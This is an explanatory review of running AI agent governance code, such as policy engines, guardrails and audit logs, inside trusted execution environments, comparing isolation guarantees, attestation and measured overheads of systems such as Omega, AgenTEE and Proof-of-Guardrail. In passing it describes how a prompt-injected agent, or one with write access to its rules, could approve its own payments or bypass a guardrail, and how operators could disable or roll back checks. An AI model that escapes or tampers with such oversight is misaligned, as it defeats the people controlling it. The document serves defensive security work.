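# Running AI governance code in trusted execution environments: isolation guarantees, overheads and real-time feasibility

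## What a trusted execution environment protects, and what governance code needs

An AI agent is a program built around a large language model that works through a task in several steps. It reads documents, calls outside tools such as a database or a payment service, and uses the results to choose its next step. Companies that deploy agents add other software, called governance code, to check, limit or record what the agents do. Governance code includes policy engines, which apply explicit rules to decide whether to allow an action, guardrails, which screen the agent's inputs and outputs, and audit loggers, which keep the record. This code usually runs as ordinary software, so anyone who administers the machine can read, change or disable it.

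A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a region of a computer whose code and memory the hardware shields from everything else on the machine, including the operating system and the administrators. Arm introduced an early design, TrustZone, in 2004, and many phones rely on it. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA have since built versions for servers, where the data and the machine often belong to different companies. The same hardware could run an agent's governance code. The agent would then have to wait for each request to enter the protected region and for the verdict to come back, so whether this is worthwhile depends on how much protection it adds.

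### One payment, and who could interfere with it

Suppose a company's agent has to pay a supplier's invoice. *AgentCap* (2026), a design for authorising agents' tool calls, gives a typical sequence. The model proposes a call to the payment tool and declares an intent. A policy engine first checks the agent's standing. It then checks whether the tool is in the catalogue, whether the policy permits the declared intent, and where the arguments came from. It also checks that the session holds the prerequisites for the call and that the call would not complete a forbidden combination. If every check passes, the agent receives a token and sends it with the call to a gateway, which verifies the token, forwards the call to the tool's server and returns the result.

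For a payment, most of the protection comes from checking where the arguments came from. Policy writers mark the user's instruction and some of the application's own fields as trusted, and retrieved text as untrusted. The payment can go ahead if the recipient's account number appears in the user's instruction, but the engine refuses it if the number appears only in a document that the agent read. The declared intent provides much less protection, because the model supplies it and a hostile document may have steered the model.

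Several parties could undermine this, and the nearest is the agent. Text hidden in an invoice can redirect it (prompt injection), and if the agent can write to the folder that holds the rules, or read the key that signs the tokens, it can approve its own payments. *aiAuthZ* (2026) addresses this by keeping the policy, keys and other secrets in a separate trust domain for which the agent has no credentials.

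Another potential attacker is the operator, whoever controls the machine. On an ordinary cloud server, the operator controls the hypervisor, the software that runs several customers' virtual machines on one computer and can read and write all their memory. This access lets the operator copy the signing key, edit the list of permitted recipients, or replace the engine with one that approves everything. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of TEEs for AI agents, identifies the operator as the adversary that TEEs are primarily meant to defeat.

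Another tenant of the same machine has less power. This tenant cannot normally touch the policy engine's memory but may learn something about it from a side channel, such as the timing of shared caches. A tenant who breaks into the hypervisor gains the operator's powers. Whoever wrote the hostile invoice works through the check's inputs and does not need to tamper with the check itself.

### Three requirements from 1972

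*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) described what such a check requires. The report, written for the US Air Force, dealt with computers shared by people with different security clearances. Anderson's panel worried about a malicious user who had a legitimate account and could run arbitrary programs. An agent influenced by a hostile document is in a similar position. The panel proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. It set three requirements for this mechanism.

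- The mechanism must be tamperproof.
- The system must always invoke it. Engineers now call this complete mediation.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The third matters as much as the others, because without it nobody can establish that the first two hold. Anderson showed how a real system failed them. On the Honeywell HIS 635, a hardware register confined each user's program to its own memory. But to read or write files, the program called the GCOS III supervisor, most of which ran with that confinement suspended, so the check did not always apply. Counting the supervisor as part of the check would not have met the requirements either, because it and its supporting software contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to verify, and testers had already broken into it several times.

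Recent designs for agents address the same requirements. In *Agenra* (2026), the agent may call the interface that executes actions but may not change the policy, register trusted values or issue approvals. The design depends on protecting both the monitor and the path that dispatches calls. *Kairos* (2026) puts its monitor where all input and output passes, because a monitor at the point where the agent names a tool detects only the actions that the agent declares. *Tether* (2026) covers agents that type shell commands. These agents make no explicit "pay" call that a monitor could inspect, so *Tether* uses system calls to infer whether a command has read, copied or uploaded something. The cores of *Tether* and *Agenra* are written in Lean, a language in which programmers can prove properties of their code, which is a modern way to meet the third requirement.

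A TEE mainly helps with the first requirement. It can protect a policy engine from an administrator, but it does not send the agent's actions to that engine. It helps with the third requirement only if the protected region contains little besides the engine.

### How the protection works

AMD's SEV-SNP, which protects a whole virtual machine, is a good worked example. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a primer from the firm Confidential.ai, explains in detail how it works.

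Protection begins at loading, when the Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the AMD chip, creates a fresh encryption key for the new virtual machine. It also computes a cryptographic hash of the machine's initial contents, called the measurement. This is a short fingerprint that changes if a single byte changes. The measurement covers only what the machine held at launch, so the policy engine needs its own way of checking any rule file it downloads later.

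While the virtual machine runs, the memory controller encrypts everything that leaves the processor package for the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back. The hypervisor never holds the key, but it still decides which physical page of memory each of the virtual machine's addresses maps to. It could therefore put back an old page without reading it, and the policy engine would then use last week's list of approved suppliers.

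SEV-SNP closes the gap with a table that records which virtual machine owns each page and the address where the page belongs. Suppose the supplier list sits at address A, on physical page X, and the hypervisor tries to put page Y behind A instead. The instruction that assigns Y always clears the flag that marks Y as accepted. When the policy engine next reads A, the processor finds the flag clear and raises a fault. The virtual machine had already accepted a page at that address, so the fault must mean that someone has switched the page, and the virtual machine should stop. A read of private memory therefore returns either what the virtual machine last wrote there or an error.

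Every protected region depends on something outside it. The hypervisor starts the virtual machine, which runs until it needs something from outside or an interrupt arrives. At each exit, the hardware encrypts the contents of the processor's registers before the hypervisor takes over. If the protected code needs a service, it writes a request to a page it has deliberately left unencrypted. Network traffic normally passes through this kind of shared memory too, so the payment request and the verdict need their own encryption. Each crossing between the protected region and the outside also takes time.

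Governance code must keep its keys, spending totals and audit log between runs, usually in sealed storage. Code in the TEE encrypts the data and writes it to ordinary disk. The hardware derives the encryption key from a secret in the chip and, typically, from the measurement, so altered code, or the same code on another chip, gets a different key and cannot decrypt the file. Sealing does not prove that the file is the latest version. Forough and colleagues warn that an operator can return a TEE to an older snapshot unless the designers add a separate mechanism to detect this. Such a rollback could undermine a payment check. For example, *aiAuthZ* limits the number of calls to each tool, and an operator who restored yesterday's counter would give the agent the calls it had left yesterday.

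Remote attestation lets a distant party find out what is running. The Secure Processor signs a report containing the measurement, using a key derived from values stored in fuses when AMD made the chip. The distant party, such as the payment service, checks the signature against AMD's certificates and compares the measurement with the one it expects. It normally supplies a random number to include in the report, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new. It releases a secret, such as the key for signing payment tokens, only after these checks pass.

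A verifier needs a reliable source for the expected hash, because a hash identifies a program without describing what it does, and even a backdoored policy engine gets a valid signature on its own hash. According to *They don't care about this* (2026), a study of whether outsiders can reproduce the software that TEEs run, Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP give a single measurement, while Intel TDX has five registers, four of which can change during operation. Those four could record the rule file that arrived after launch.

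### What each design leaves inside the boundary

Products called TEEs differ in where the boundary lies. The more software the boundary encloses, the larger the trusted computing base (TCB), which is everything that must work correctly for the protection to hold.

| Design | Inside the boundary | Who and what the user must trust | Where it is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Part of one program, with no operating system | Intel and the enclosed code | Xeon server processors |
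| AMD SEV-SNP | A whole virtual machine | AMD, its firmware, and the operating system inside the virtual machine | Major clouds |
| Intel TDX | A whole virtual machine | Intel, its TDX module, and the operating system inside the virtual machine | Major clouds |
| Arm TrustZone | One "secure world" with its own operating system | The chip maker, the secure operating system and whoever supplies it | Phones and embedded devices |
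| Arm CCA | A whole virtual machine, which Arm calls a realm | The chip maker, the firmware that manages realms, and the operating system inside | Not in production clouds as of early 2026 |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | A small virtual machine split off from a customer's larger one | Amazon Web Services (AWS), including its hypervisor, and the enclosed code | AWS only |
| NVIDIA H100 in confidential mode | Memory and computation on the graphics processor | NVIDIA, plus a TEE on the main processor | Data centres |

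SGX comes closest to Anderson's third requirement. In *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer*, Michaud, Ramezanian and colleagues (2025) credit designs of this type with the smallest TCB, because the developer chooses exactly what goes into the protected region, or enclave. The developer also has to divide the program correctly, and a mistake can leak secrets to the host. In the first version of SGX, all the enclaves on a machine shared about 128 MB of protected memory, which is enough for a rule-based policy engine but usually too small for a guardrail that is itself a language model.

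Confidential virtual machines, the name for SEV-SNP and TDX guests, spare the developer this work because existing software runs in them unchanged. However, their TCB includes a full operating system, and a Linux kernel is far larger than the supervisor that Anderson's panel judged impossible to verify. A company that moves its policy engine into a confidential virtual machine therefore makes progress on the first requirement, protection against the operator, but not on the third. Arm's CCA has the same trade-off, and it was still absent from production clouds in early 2026, according to *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026). TrustZone is much more widely deployed, but it offers a single secure world with a fixed operating system, which suits a phone better than a server shared by customers who do not trust one another.

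A company that runs an agent on AWS can use a Nitro Enclave to protect the policy engine from its own administrators, but it must still trust AWS, whose hypervisor isolates the enclave. The enclave has no disk, no outside network connection and no way for anyone to log in, and it communicates with its parent virtual machine over one local channel. Michaud and colleagues note that the role of Amazon's dedicated hardware is unclear. This protection may be enough if the check is meant to bind the company's own staff, such as bank employees who might loosen the payment rules, but not if it must also bind the cloud provider.

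The graphics processor matters for guardrails that use a model. In confidential mode, the H100 keeps the model's data in a protected part of its memory and exchanges data with the main processor in encrypted form. Forough and colleagues stress that the H100 cannot by itself establish that the system is trustworthy and needs SEV-SNP or TDX on the main processor as its root of trust.

Even designs that exclude the hypervisor do not fully protect against the machine's owner. Asad and colleagues point out that SEV-SNP's threat model trusts whoever physically hosts the hardware not to attack the chip or its memory connections, and in today's clouds that host is typically the same company that runs the hypervisor, which the model does not trust. Researchers have demonstrated practical physical attacks, so relying on the host carries a real risk.

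### What a TEE guarantees and what it leaves open

Within those limits, a TEE prevents the host from reading a policy engine's memory, which protects the signing key, and from altering its code or data undetected, which protects the rules. It also lets an outsider verify which code the machine loaded. Shared caches and other shared hardware may still leak information, and vendors exclude many such side channels from their guarantees.

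A trusted execution environment does not guarantee availability. The operator schedules the virtual machine and can pause it, deprive it of resources or shut it down. The effect depends on the software around the check. With tokens in the style of *AgentCap*, a stopped policy engine issues no tokens, so the gateway forwards nothing. The system fails closed, and the operator can stop payments this way but cannot approve them. If the agent's software instead proceeds whenever the check times out, the operator can bypass even a well-protected policy engine by switching it off.

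The hardware also does not make the code correct. A rule with the wrong limit, or a bug that a crafted request can trigger, behaves the same inside a TEE as outside. Attestation will accurately report that the faulty version is running, but this helps only someone who already knows that the version is faulty.

Inputs are a harder problem, because even a correct engine can make a wrong decision if its inputs are false. *Agenra* describes a compromised directory that returns the wrong address even though the monitor follows its lookup rule correctly. In the payment example, a false account number in the supplier database would do the same damage, and the TEE would protect the resulting wrong decision from interference.

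The sources disagree on whether a TEE protects against prompt injection. *TessPay* (2026), a design for payments by agents, runs the agent in a TEE as a defence against injection attacks and supplies attestation as proof that the agent stayed there throughout the payment. Forough and colleagues hold that a TEE does not stop such attacks, and they are right. The hostile instruction arrives as ordinary text, and the model processes it without any change to the measured code, so the attestation would be the same for a hijacked agent as for a sound one. A rule about where the recipient's account number came from can stop a false payment, whether the rule runs inside or outside a TEE.

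The remaining gap is that the hardware cannot control an approved call once it leaves the TEE. If the gateway runs as ordinary software on the operator's machine, the operator can remove the line that verifies tokens. Either the gateway needs protection too, or the payment service has to verify the token itself.

### Protection from the host is not protection from the agent

A TEE isolates its contents from the rest of the machine but does not, by itself, isolate them from each other. The simplest way to adopt one is to turn on confidential mode for the virtual machine that holds both the agent and its policy engine. This protects both from the operator, but it does not protect the policy engine from the agent.

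Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025) write in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* that confidential virtual machines have no built-in sandbox, that all code in them runs at equivalent privilege by default, and that a compromised agent can reach the components beside it. Ordinary operating-system permissions still apply, but they fail if the kernel that enforces them is compromised, and an agent that runs shell commands has many chances to probe that kernel.

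*aiAuthZ* keeps the policy engine on another machine, where the agent cannot reach the rules but that machine's administrator can. To keep the rules out of reach of both, the engine needs either its own TEE, with the agent outside it, or a second barrier between it and the agent inside a shared TEE.

Bodea and colleagues built the second kind, a system called Omega. It uses a feature of SEV-SNP that divides a virtual machine into four privilege levels, from 0 (the most powerful) to 3. The table that records the owner of each memory page also records what each level may do with that page. Code can restrict less privileged levels but cannot raise its own permissions. Omega runs a small trusted monitor at level 0 and the orchestrator at level 1. The orchestrator starts the agents, intercepts their operations and checks their messages to tools and other agents against the policy. The agents and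 the language model run at level 2. Even an agent that takes over everything at level 2 cannot write to the memory that holds the policy engine, because the processor blocks the access.

Because there are few privilege levels, many agents have to share one, so Omega isolates each agent in a software sandbox. Its threat model treats agents, models and tools as untrusted until Omega has measured them, then assumes that each behaves according to its measurement. It does not cover components compromised later. Prompt injection can take control of an agent without changing anything that Omega measured. The privilege levels still protect the policy engine from such an agent, but any other protection depends on whether the policy forbids what the agent tries to do.

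## The case that isolation costs little because agents are slow

Agents have to wait for an isolated policy engine, but they already spend most of their time waiting for a language model to write the next step, and then for a tool to search the web, run a program or query a database. These waits often last seconds, while a policy check takes milliseconds. On this view, a company can isolate every check without anyone noticing the delay.

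The argument depends on how long the checks take relative to the rest of the agent's step. Suppose a step takes m seconds of model time and w seconds of tool time, and the agent's actions in that step need k checks of c seconds each. The checks then lengthen the step by the fraction k × c / (m + w). One check in Omega, the system that Bodea and colleagues built, takes about 40 milliseconds. If the model takes two seconds and the tools take no time, one check lengthens the step by about 2%, and any tool time makes that percentage smaller.

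### How long a step takes

In recent measurements, most agents took well over two seconds a step. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) timed agents on scientific data-analysis tasks, such as estimating the redshift of galaxies. The median time to generate one step ranged from 2.4 to 4.6 seconds across the five models, and the tools took longer than the models did. The agents completed between 3.6 and 7.2 steps a minute, so a whole step lasted roughly 8 to 17 seconds. A 40-millisecond check would lengthen such a step by less than 0.5%.

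Researchers disagree about how much of an agent's running time goes to the model and how much to tools. Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, traced Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, while it ran on two open models. Even on a set of assistant tasks with many web searches, tools took at most 28.7% of the time. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) puts the tools' share at between 13% and 48%. In *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026), which covers ten applications with runs of seconds to several hours, components other than the model took most of the time. The split depends on the task and on how fast the model runs, but it matters little here because a governance check is short compared with either model or tool time.

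Tool delays also vary so much that a user could hardly notice the delay added by the check. According to *SPORK* (2026), which proposes a way to speed up agents, half of the tool calls in one web-research benchmark finished within 1.19 seconds, while the slowest 5% took 70 seconds or more.

The delays add up slowly over a task. In most of the set-ups that Yuan and colleagues tested, agents averaged between 12 and 62 turns, where a turn is one round of tool calls and results. One check per turn would add between 0.5 and 2.5 seconds to a task. In their longest run, a model kept retrying edits that failed and reached 786 turns, so checks would have added about half a minute.

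Start-up is a more serious source of delay. In *AgentCgroup* (2026), a study of the computing resources that agents use, starting the agent and its container (a packaged program that shares its machine's operating-system kernel) took 31% to 48% of total task time. A protected environment that starts slowly could therefore delay a user far more than the checks that run inside it.

### Why Omega puts many agents in one machine

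The simplest way to protect a set of agents is to give each one its own confidential virtual machine (CVM). Bodea and colleagues found that a CVM on AMD SEV-SNP takes about 18 seconds to start, roughly the time Omega takes to run 455 policy checks. The hardware also limits a server to about 500 CVMs at once.

A simulation of a busy service assigned 12 hours of request records from Microsoft's Azure cloud to 10,000 agents on 64 servers. With one confidential virtual machine (CVM) per agent, the median wait before an agent could start on a request was 1.8 seconds, and the slowest 1% of requests waited more than 38 seconds.

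Omega avoids most of this by running many agents inside one CVM, at a lower privilege level than the orchestrator. The layer that handles storage, the network and the graphics processor runs at the orchestrator's level.

Each agent runs in a sandbox with its own memory and no direct access to the network or other devices. It can reach the outside only through a short list of functions, which send requests to the orchestrator to query the model, call a tool, message another agent, save the agent's state or return a result. If the sandbox holds, the orchestrator has complete mediation, because the agent has no other way to act on the world.

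The company that supplies the agent writes a policy with blanks, and the user fills in the values, such as the servers that the agent may contact. A policy can restrict servers, functions and function arguments, limit how often the agent calls a function, or require the user to confirm a call. If no rule allows a tool, Omega refuses the call. A compiler translates the policy into rules for Open Policy Agent, an existing open-source policy engine.

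Omega applies these rules to tool calls and to messages between agents, but not to an agent's requests to its model. The reasoning is that a bad plan from the model can only be carried out through a call.

### One payment through Omega

A rule for the supplier payment could combine several conditions that Omega's policy language provides:

```
allow_payment :- endpointIs(s) ∧ isInList(s, approved_servers)
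                 ∧ functionIs("transfer")
                 ∧ le(numCalls("transfer"), 1)
                 ∧ userAllows("transfer")
```

This rule allows a transfer only through an approved server, only once, and only if the user confirms it.

The agent first sends the invoice and its instructions to the model. The orchestrator passes them on through shared memory, and the model replies with a request to transfer money. The request follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. It is only text and has no effect until the agent's code passes it to the function for tool calls.

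In the full design, the processor then switches from the agent's privilege level to the orchestrator's. The policy engine reads the server, the function and the arguments from the message and evaluates the rule. If a condition fails, the request is blocked and the agent receives an error, but the model can read the error and try something else. If every condition holds, the orchestrator passes the request to the layer with the network connection, which sends it to the payment server.

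A logger records the call and the decision in an append-only log whose format reveals later changes. When the task ends, the user receives the relevant part of this log with the result. Omega writes log entries in batches to save time, so an operator who shut the machine down at the right moment could presumably destroy the last few.

Omega also defends against rollback by numbering each entry in an agent's saved memory with a counter that can only go up, so an old copy no longer matches the current count. Forough and colleagues consider Omega one of the more complete systems of its kind, but judge that it does not fully solve the rollback problem when agents delegate work through long chains.

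### What the tests measured

Bodea and colleagues timed the policy check while gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, called simulated tools. A check took 39.8 milliseconds on average. The model took about 1.67 seconds per request, so checking added less than 2.5% to that time. This is direct evidence that isolated checks add little delay. With real tools the share would be even smaller, because the tools themselves take time to run.

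A second test compared whole systems on WebArena, a benchmark in which agents complete everyday tasks on copies of websites, such as tracking an order in a shop. The researchers left out two of its six websites, partly for technical reasons, and ran a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on a server with one H100 graphics processor. They ran the agents in containers, in ordinary virtual machines, in CVMs with one agent each, and in Omega. To compare tasks of different lengths, they divided each task's total time by its number of turns.

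| Alternative to Omega | Time to start one agent | Omega's time per turn | Omega's memory use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containers | About 0.03 seconds | 36% longer | 1.54 GiB more |
| One ordinary virtual machine per agent | About 6.5 seconds | 7% longer | About 18% as much |
| One CVM per agent | About 18 seconds | 5% to 20% shorter | About 9% as much |

Omega starts an agent in about a tenth of a second, not counting attestation, which can take several seconds more. The memory comparison used idle agents. In the simulation of the busy service, Omega's delays stayed close to those of containers. Agents that share a CVM can also exchange messages through shared memory, which was three to seven times faster than the other set-ups' web requests.

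These results make a good case for Omega over one CVM per agent. They give less support to the paper's broader claims that Omega "achieves high performance" (abstract) and "matches the performance of non-confidential deployments" (introduction). If a company that already runs its agents in containers switched to Omega, each turn would take about a third longer.

The 7% figure probably understates how far Omega would lag behind an ordinary virtual machine in steady use. The total times include starting the agent, which takes the virtual machine more than six seconds and Omega almost none. An agent that runs all day starts only once, so Omega's faster startup would offset less of its lag. Containers start about as quickly as Omega, so the 36% figure is a better guide to the continuing overhead.

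The cause of that 36% is not entirely clear. Bodea and colleagues point out that the containers and ordinary virtual machines ran the graphics processor with its confidential mode off, and turning it off makes the model faster. But when they tested the model's throughput separately, ordinary and confidential virtual machines differed by less than 3%, so this mode probably explains only a small part. Network traffic may explain more, because a CVM does extra copying and encryption for everything it sends, and agents that browse websites send a lot of requests.

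The 2.5% overhead comes from checking an action, while the 36% comes from moving the agent, its model and its checks into protected hardware together. A check takes about the same time however long the model thinks, so its overhead is negligible when the agent is slow. But if all the work runs more slowly inside the protected region, an agent with more work to do loses more time. The slowness of agents is therefore a much better argument for isolating the policy engine than for isolating everything. A company that only wants to protect its rules from the operator could leave the agent in a container and add only the time for the check and the trip to it.

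### The isolation that the prototype lacked

A larger problem with the evidence from Omega is that Bodea and colleagues ran all their tests without the processor's privilege levels, which they state their prototype does not yet use. The tests therefore lacked the barrier that is supposed to keep an agent away from the policy engine, and the 39.8 milliseconds include the time to evaluate the rules but not the time to cross that barrier.

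The Omega paper estimates the missing overhead instead. It times a switch between privilege levels, counts how often an agent would call Omega's functions, and concludes that switching would add at most 0.03% to the total time. This may be too low because it counts only calls to Omega's own functions. An ordinary Python program also relies on its operating system for memory, files and timers. In the full design, that operating system sits one level above the agent, so some of these requests could require switches too. But even if the true switching time were a hundred times the estimate, it would add only 3%, so the conclusion about speed would probably still hold.

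The conclusion about security has much less support, because the prototype had no barrier to test. Omega's policies blocked malicious tool calls in tests, which shows that the rules were right for those attacks, but not whether a hijacked agent could reach the engine that enforces them. Adding the barrier might also require design changes that slow the system down, and nobody has estimated that effect.

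Running several agents in one CVM carries a risk, even with the privilege levels in place. When each agent has its own CVM, the hardware keeps them apart, and an attacker who takes over one CVM still has to break into the next. In Omega, all the agents share one privilege level, and the layer above them, which runs on Linux, controls which memory each may use. A serious bug in that layer could expose every agent in the CVM, along with the policy engine. A company that runs all the agents for its own staff might accept this risk in return for lower memory use and faster starts, but it is harder to accept when the agents belong to customers who do not trust one another.

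### AgenTEE: a separate machine for each component

In *AgenTEE*, Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues (2026) make the opposite choice and separate the parts of a single agent. Their system is for phones and other personal devices that run both the agent and its model locally. One company may supply the agent's code, another the model, and others the apps that the agent uses, such as a banking app. Each company has secrets to keep from the others and from the device's operating system. AgenTEE therefore uses Arm CCA to put the agent, the model and the apps into separate confidential virtual machines, called realms.

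In CCA, the hypervisor still allocates memory and processor time, but a much smaller piece of firmware controls access to the realms. Abdollahi and colleagues put the hypervisor at about 300,000 lines of code and this firmware at about 27,000.

Each realm starts from a public software image that contains no secrets. After remote attestation, the company that owns the component sends the confidential part, such as the model's weights, over an encrypted connection. Once the realms have verified one another, they communicate through shared memory that the device's operating system cannot read. The user types into an ordinary app, which forwards the request to the agent's realm.

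AgenTEE has no separate policy engine, but a designer could add one in its own realm. Neither the agent nor the device's operating system could then alter the rules.

Chips with CCA were not on sale when the researchers ran their tests, so they used OpenCCA, a research prototype that imitates CCA on a single-board computer, the Radxa Rock 5B. They warn that OpenCCA cannot be used to predict exactly how real CCA hardware will perform. They built two agents, a chatbot and a travel planner, and ran each with two small language models. For each combination, they compared AgenTEE with two ordinary processes and with two ordinary virtual machines, taking the median of nine queries.

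AgenTEE took about 4% to 5% longer than ordinary processes and at most about 2.5% longer than ordinary virtual machines. For example, the chatbot with the smaller model took 93.5 seconds when run as ordinary processes, 96.3 seconds in virtual machines and 98.3 seconds in AgenTEE.

The queries took between a minute and a half and eight minutes, so even an extra second for crossing between realms would have changed the percentages only slightly. It is more useful to compare the time the model spent on a query with the total time the agent waited. In both chatbot tests, these differed by about 0.03 seconds, which includes sending the prompt to another realm and receiving the answer. This is only a rough guide, because the researchers took the median of each time separately, and in one of the travel-planner tests the gap was almost four seconds. Still, most of AgenTEE's overhead came from running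 the model inside a protected machine. Passing messages added little time, which is consistent with the argument that isolation matters little when agents are slow.

Abdollahi and colleagues timed only the connection between the agent and its model. They did not time calls to apps in other realms, and their system had no policy check. A governed agent would need both, possibly several times in one step. They also expect queries to run much faster on current phones, and faster still once CCA gives realms secure access to graphics processors. If a phone could answer in two seconds and the exchange between realms still took 0.03 seconds, each exchange would add about 1.5% to the response time.

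## The case for proving to outsiders that the checks ran

A company that runs an agent can check its own servers to see whether the guardrail is on, but its customers can't, and auditors and regulators can only if the company lets them in. The company could therefore drop a slow guardrail to save money and still advertise it. People who worry about this value TEEs mainly because remote attestation lets outsiders check the company's claim for themselves, and they consider that worth some delay.

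Developers could reassure users by publishing the whole agent, but most regard their prompts as trade secrets. An auditor could inspect the agent in private, but agents now answer strangers on many chat platforms, and no single auditor has everyone's trust. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) proposes publishing only the guardrail and proving that it ran.

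### From a public guardrail to a signed reply

The public part of their system is a wrapper program that contains the guardrail and its settings. The private part is the developer's agent. Both run in one enclave, and a reply goes through these steps:

1. The developer loads the wrapper into the enclave, and the platform computes its measurement, m.
2. The developer loads the private agent into the running wrapper. The measurement does not cover the agent, which stays secret.
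3. A user sends an input, x. The wrapper runs the agent, applies the guardrail to what goes in and out, including any tool calls, and obtains a response, r.
4. The wrapper computes a hash of the input and response together, d = Hash(x, r). The platform then signs a document that contains both m and d.
5. The user checks that the signature traces back to the platform's maker, that m matches the measurement of the published wrapper, and that d matches the hash of the input sent and the response received.

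If all three checks pass, the published guardrail ran before the user got this response.

Jin and colleagues built the system on AWS Nitro Enclaves for OpenClaw, an open-source agent. The agent can reach a language model only through a small server inside the enclave, which also runs the guardrail. Nitro suits this purpose because the system is meant to guard against the developer who rents the machine, not against AWS.

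The researchers tried changing a line of the guardrail's code, a random byte of the signed document, and the response. Verification caught the change in all 210 trials. This confirms that they connected the checks correctly, but any sound signature scheme would pass these tests, and nobody tried to forge an attestation by attacking the hardware. The wrapper is a more likely weak point. If the unmeasured agent can run commands inside the enclave, it may be able to bypass the guardrail, so Jin and colleagues suggest that developers load only prompts, which cannot execute.

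### How much slower and dearer it was

Jin and colleagues timed two guardrails, Llama Guard 3 and Loki. Llama Guard 3 is a language model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. Loki picks out the factual claims in a response and checks them by searching the web. The agent used OpenAI's GPT-5.1.

| Task | In the enclave | Without a TEE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety check with Llama Guard 3 | 0.55 ± 0.22 s | 0.42 ± 0.25 s | 29.7% |
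| Writing the response (chat prompts) | 2.83 ± 1.66 s | 2.05 ± 0.53 s | 38.0% |
| Fact check with Loki | 20.4 ± 12.1 s | 16.0 ± 9.6 s | 27.8% |
| Writing the response (factual questions) | 2.41 ± 0.73 s | 1.93 ± 0.47 s | 24.8% |

Generating the signed document took another 97.8 milliseconds, and verifying it took the user 5.1 milliseconds. Most of the delay therefore comes from running the agent and guardrail in the enclave. Jin and colleagues attribute that delay to encryption and the proxies that carry network traffic in and out. They give the average slowdown as 34%, which matches the two chat-prompt rows; the average of all four rows is 30%.

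These percentages are less precise than they look. Responses to the chat prompts took 0.78 seconds longer in the enclave, but the spread of those times was more than twice that difference. The paper does not state how many requests the researchers timed, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to chance. Some slowdown is likely, because all four tasks were slower in the enclave. However, GPT-5.1 and Llama Guard both ran on other companies' servers, and heavy load there could also have affected the results. The figures are also a poor guide to a rule-based policy engine, which may not need a network.

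The enclave needed a machine that costs $0.192 an hour, about 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a small ordinary machine that can run OpenClaw. The enclave's machine costs more mainly because a Nitro Enclave has to hold its whole software environment in memory. A month of continuous use costs about $138 instead of about $7.50, a difference that a hobbyist would notice but a company whose agent pays suppliers would not.

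### What the signature leaves out

Because Llama Guard ran on an outside service, the proof covers the call to the guardrail model but not the model itself. The attested code fixes the address it calls and can require a particular security certificate to prevent impersonation, but it cannot verify which model the service runs. If the service switched to a smaller, less accurate classifier, every attestation would still be valid. A developer could extend the proof to the guardrail model by running it on a confidential GPU.

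Another weakness of the demonstration on the chat platform Telegram is that it signs only the response, not the input. A dishonest developer could get a signed "Yes, that is safe" to a harmless question and attach it to a dangerous one. The bot's message also includes the line "tee_verified: true", which is worthless by itself because the agent writes it. The user has to request the full document and check it with separate software.

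Even a complete proof covers only one response, so the developer could still be running an unguarded copy of the agent for other customers. A regulator can know that every action went through the check only if the services that receive the actions refuse any without proof. In the supplier example, the payment service could require a signed document with each transfer and verify it, which takes five milliseconds, before moving any money. Jin and colleagues also warn developers not to advertise a valid document as proof of safety.

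### Why attestation can take much longer

Jin and colleagues could produce a proof in a tenth of a second because the platform had already measured the wrapper when it loaded. Each new document needed only a hash of some short text and a signature. Attesting a model takes longer because the hash has to cover every byte of it, which is about 8 GB for a model with 8 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each.

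Bodea and colleagues timed each part of an attestation for Omega, averaging over 100 runs. Attesting the platform (the confidential virtual machine and its graphics processor) took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds, the agent 1.6 seconds, and the user's input and output about 0.2 seconds. A full attestation therefore takes almost 26 seconds, longer than many agents need to answer.

Most of those parts stay the same from one request to the next, so Omega measures them once and reuses the results. Bodea and colleagues call this differential attestation. When the machine starts, the AMD hardware measures a small monitor, and each later layer of software is also measured before it runs. A new user then receives a signed report that includes hashes of the graphics processor's own report and of a fresh public key. The user checks this report and completes a key exchange only once, then encrypts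 all later requests with the resulting key.

The first time anyone calls an application, Omega also hashes the application's code, model and policy, and keeps those hashes in protected memory. For later requests, it hashes only the input, the user's policy and the result. It combines the new hashes with the stored ones in a report that the user receives with the answer.

If n requests share one set of measurements, the average attestation time per request is

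25.5 / n + 0.2 seconds.

A single request takes 25.7 seconds, but the average falls to about 0.46 seconds per request for 100 requests and 0.23 seconds for 1,000. A service can therefore offer attestation with little delay per request if it answers many requests with the same model, but not if it keeps loading different models, because each new model adds measurement time.

A verifier cannot detect a later takeover of the agent from the stored hashes, but it can limit this risk by accepting each report only for a set period.

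Bodea and colleagues checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program for proving properties of security protocols. They proved that even if an attacker can read, alter or drop any network message, a user who accepts a report has a result from a genuine Omega instance. The proof assumes that the hardware's own attestation works. The prototype ran without the measured start-up that the protocol relies on, and the researchers left measurement time out of their end-to-end tests, so getting a report would add at least 0.2 seconds to the times they measured.

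### Proof that a model passed a test

Regulators may care less about one reply than about whether the model behind it has passed a safety test. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a protocol for this. The company that owns the model does not want to hand over its weights, and the auditor does not want to hand over the test questions, because the company could train the model on them. Running the test in an enclave lets both keep their data from each other.

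The enclave creates an encryption key and attests that the key belongs to it. The company and the auditor check this attestation, then the company uploads its encrypted model and the auditor uploads the encrypted test. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither side's code can interfere with the measurements, and releases a single overall score. It also publishes an attestation that ties the score to the hashes of the model and the test.

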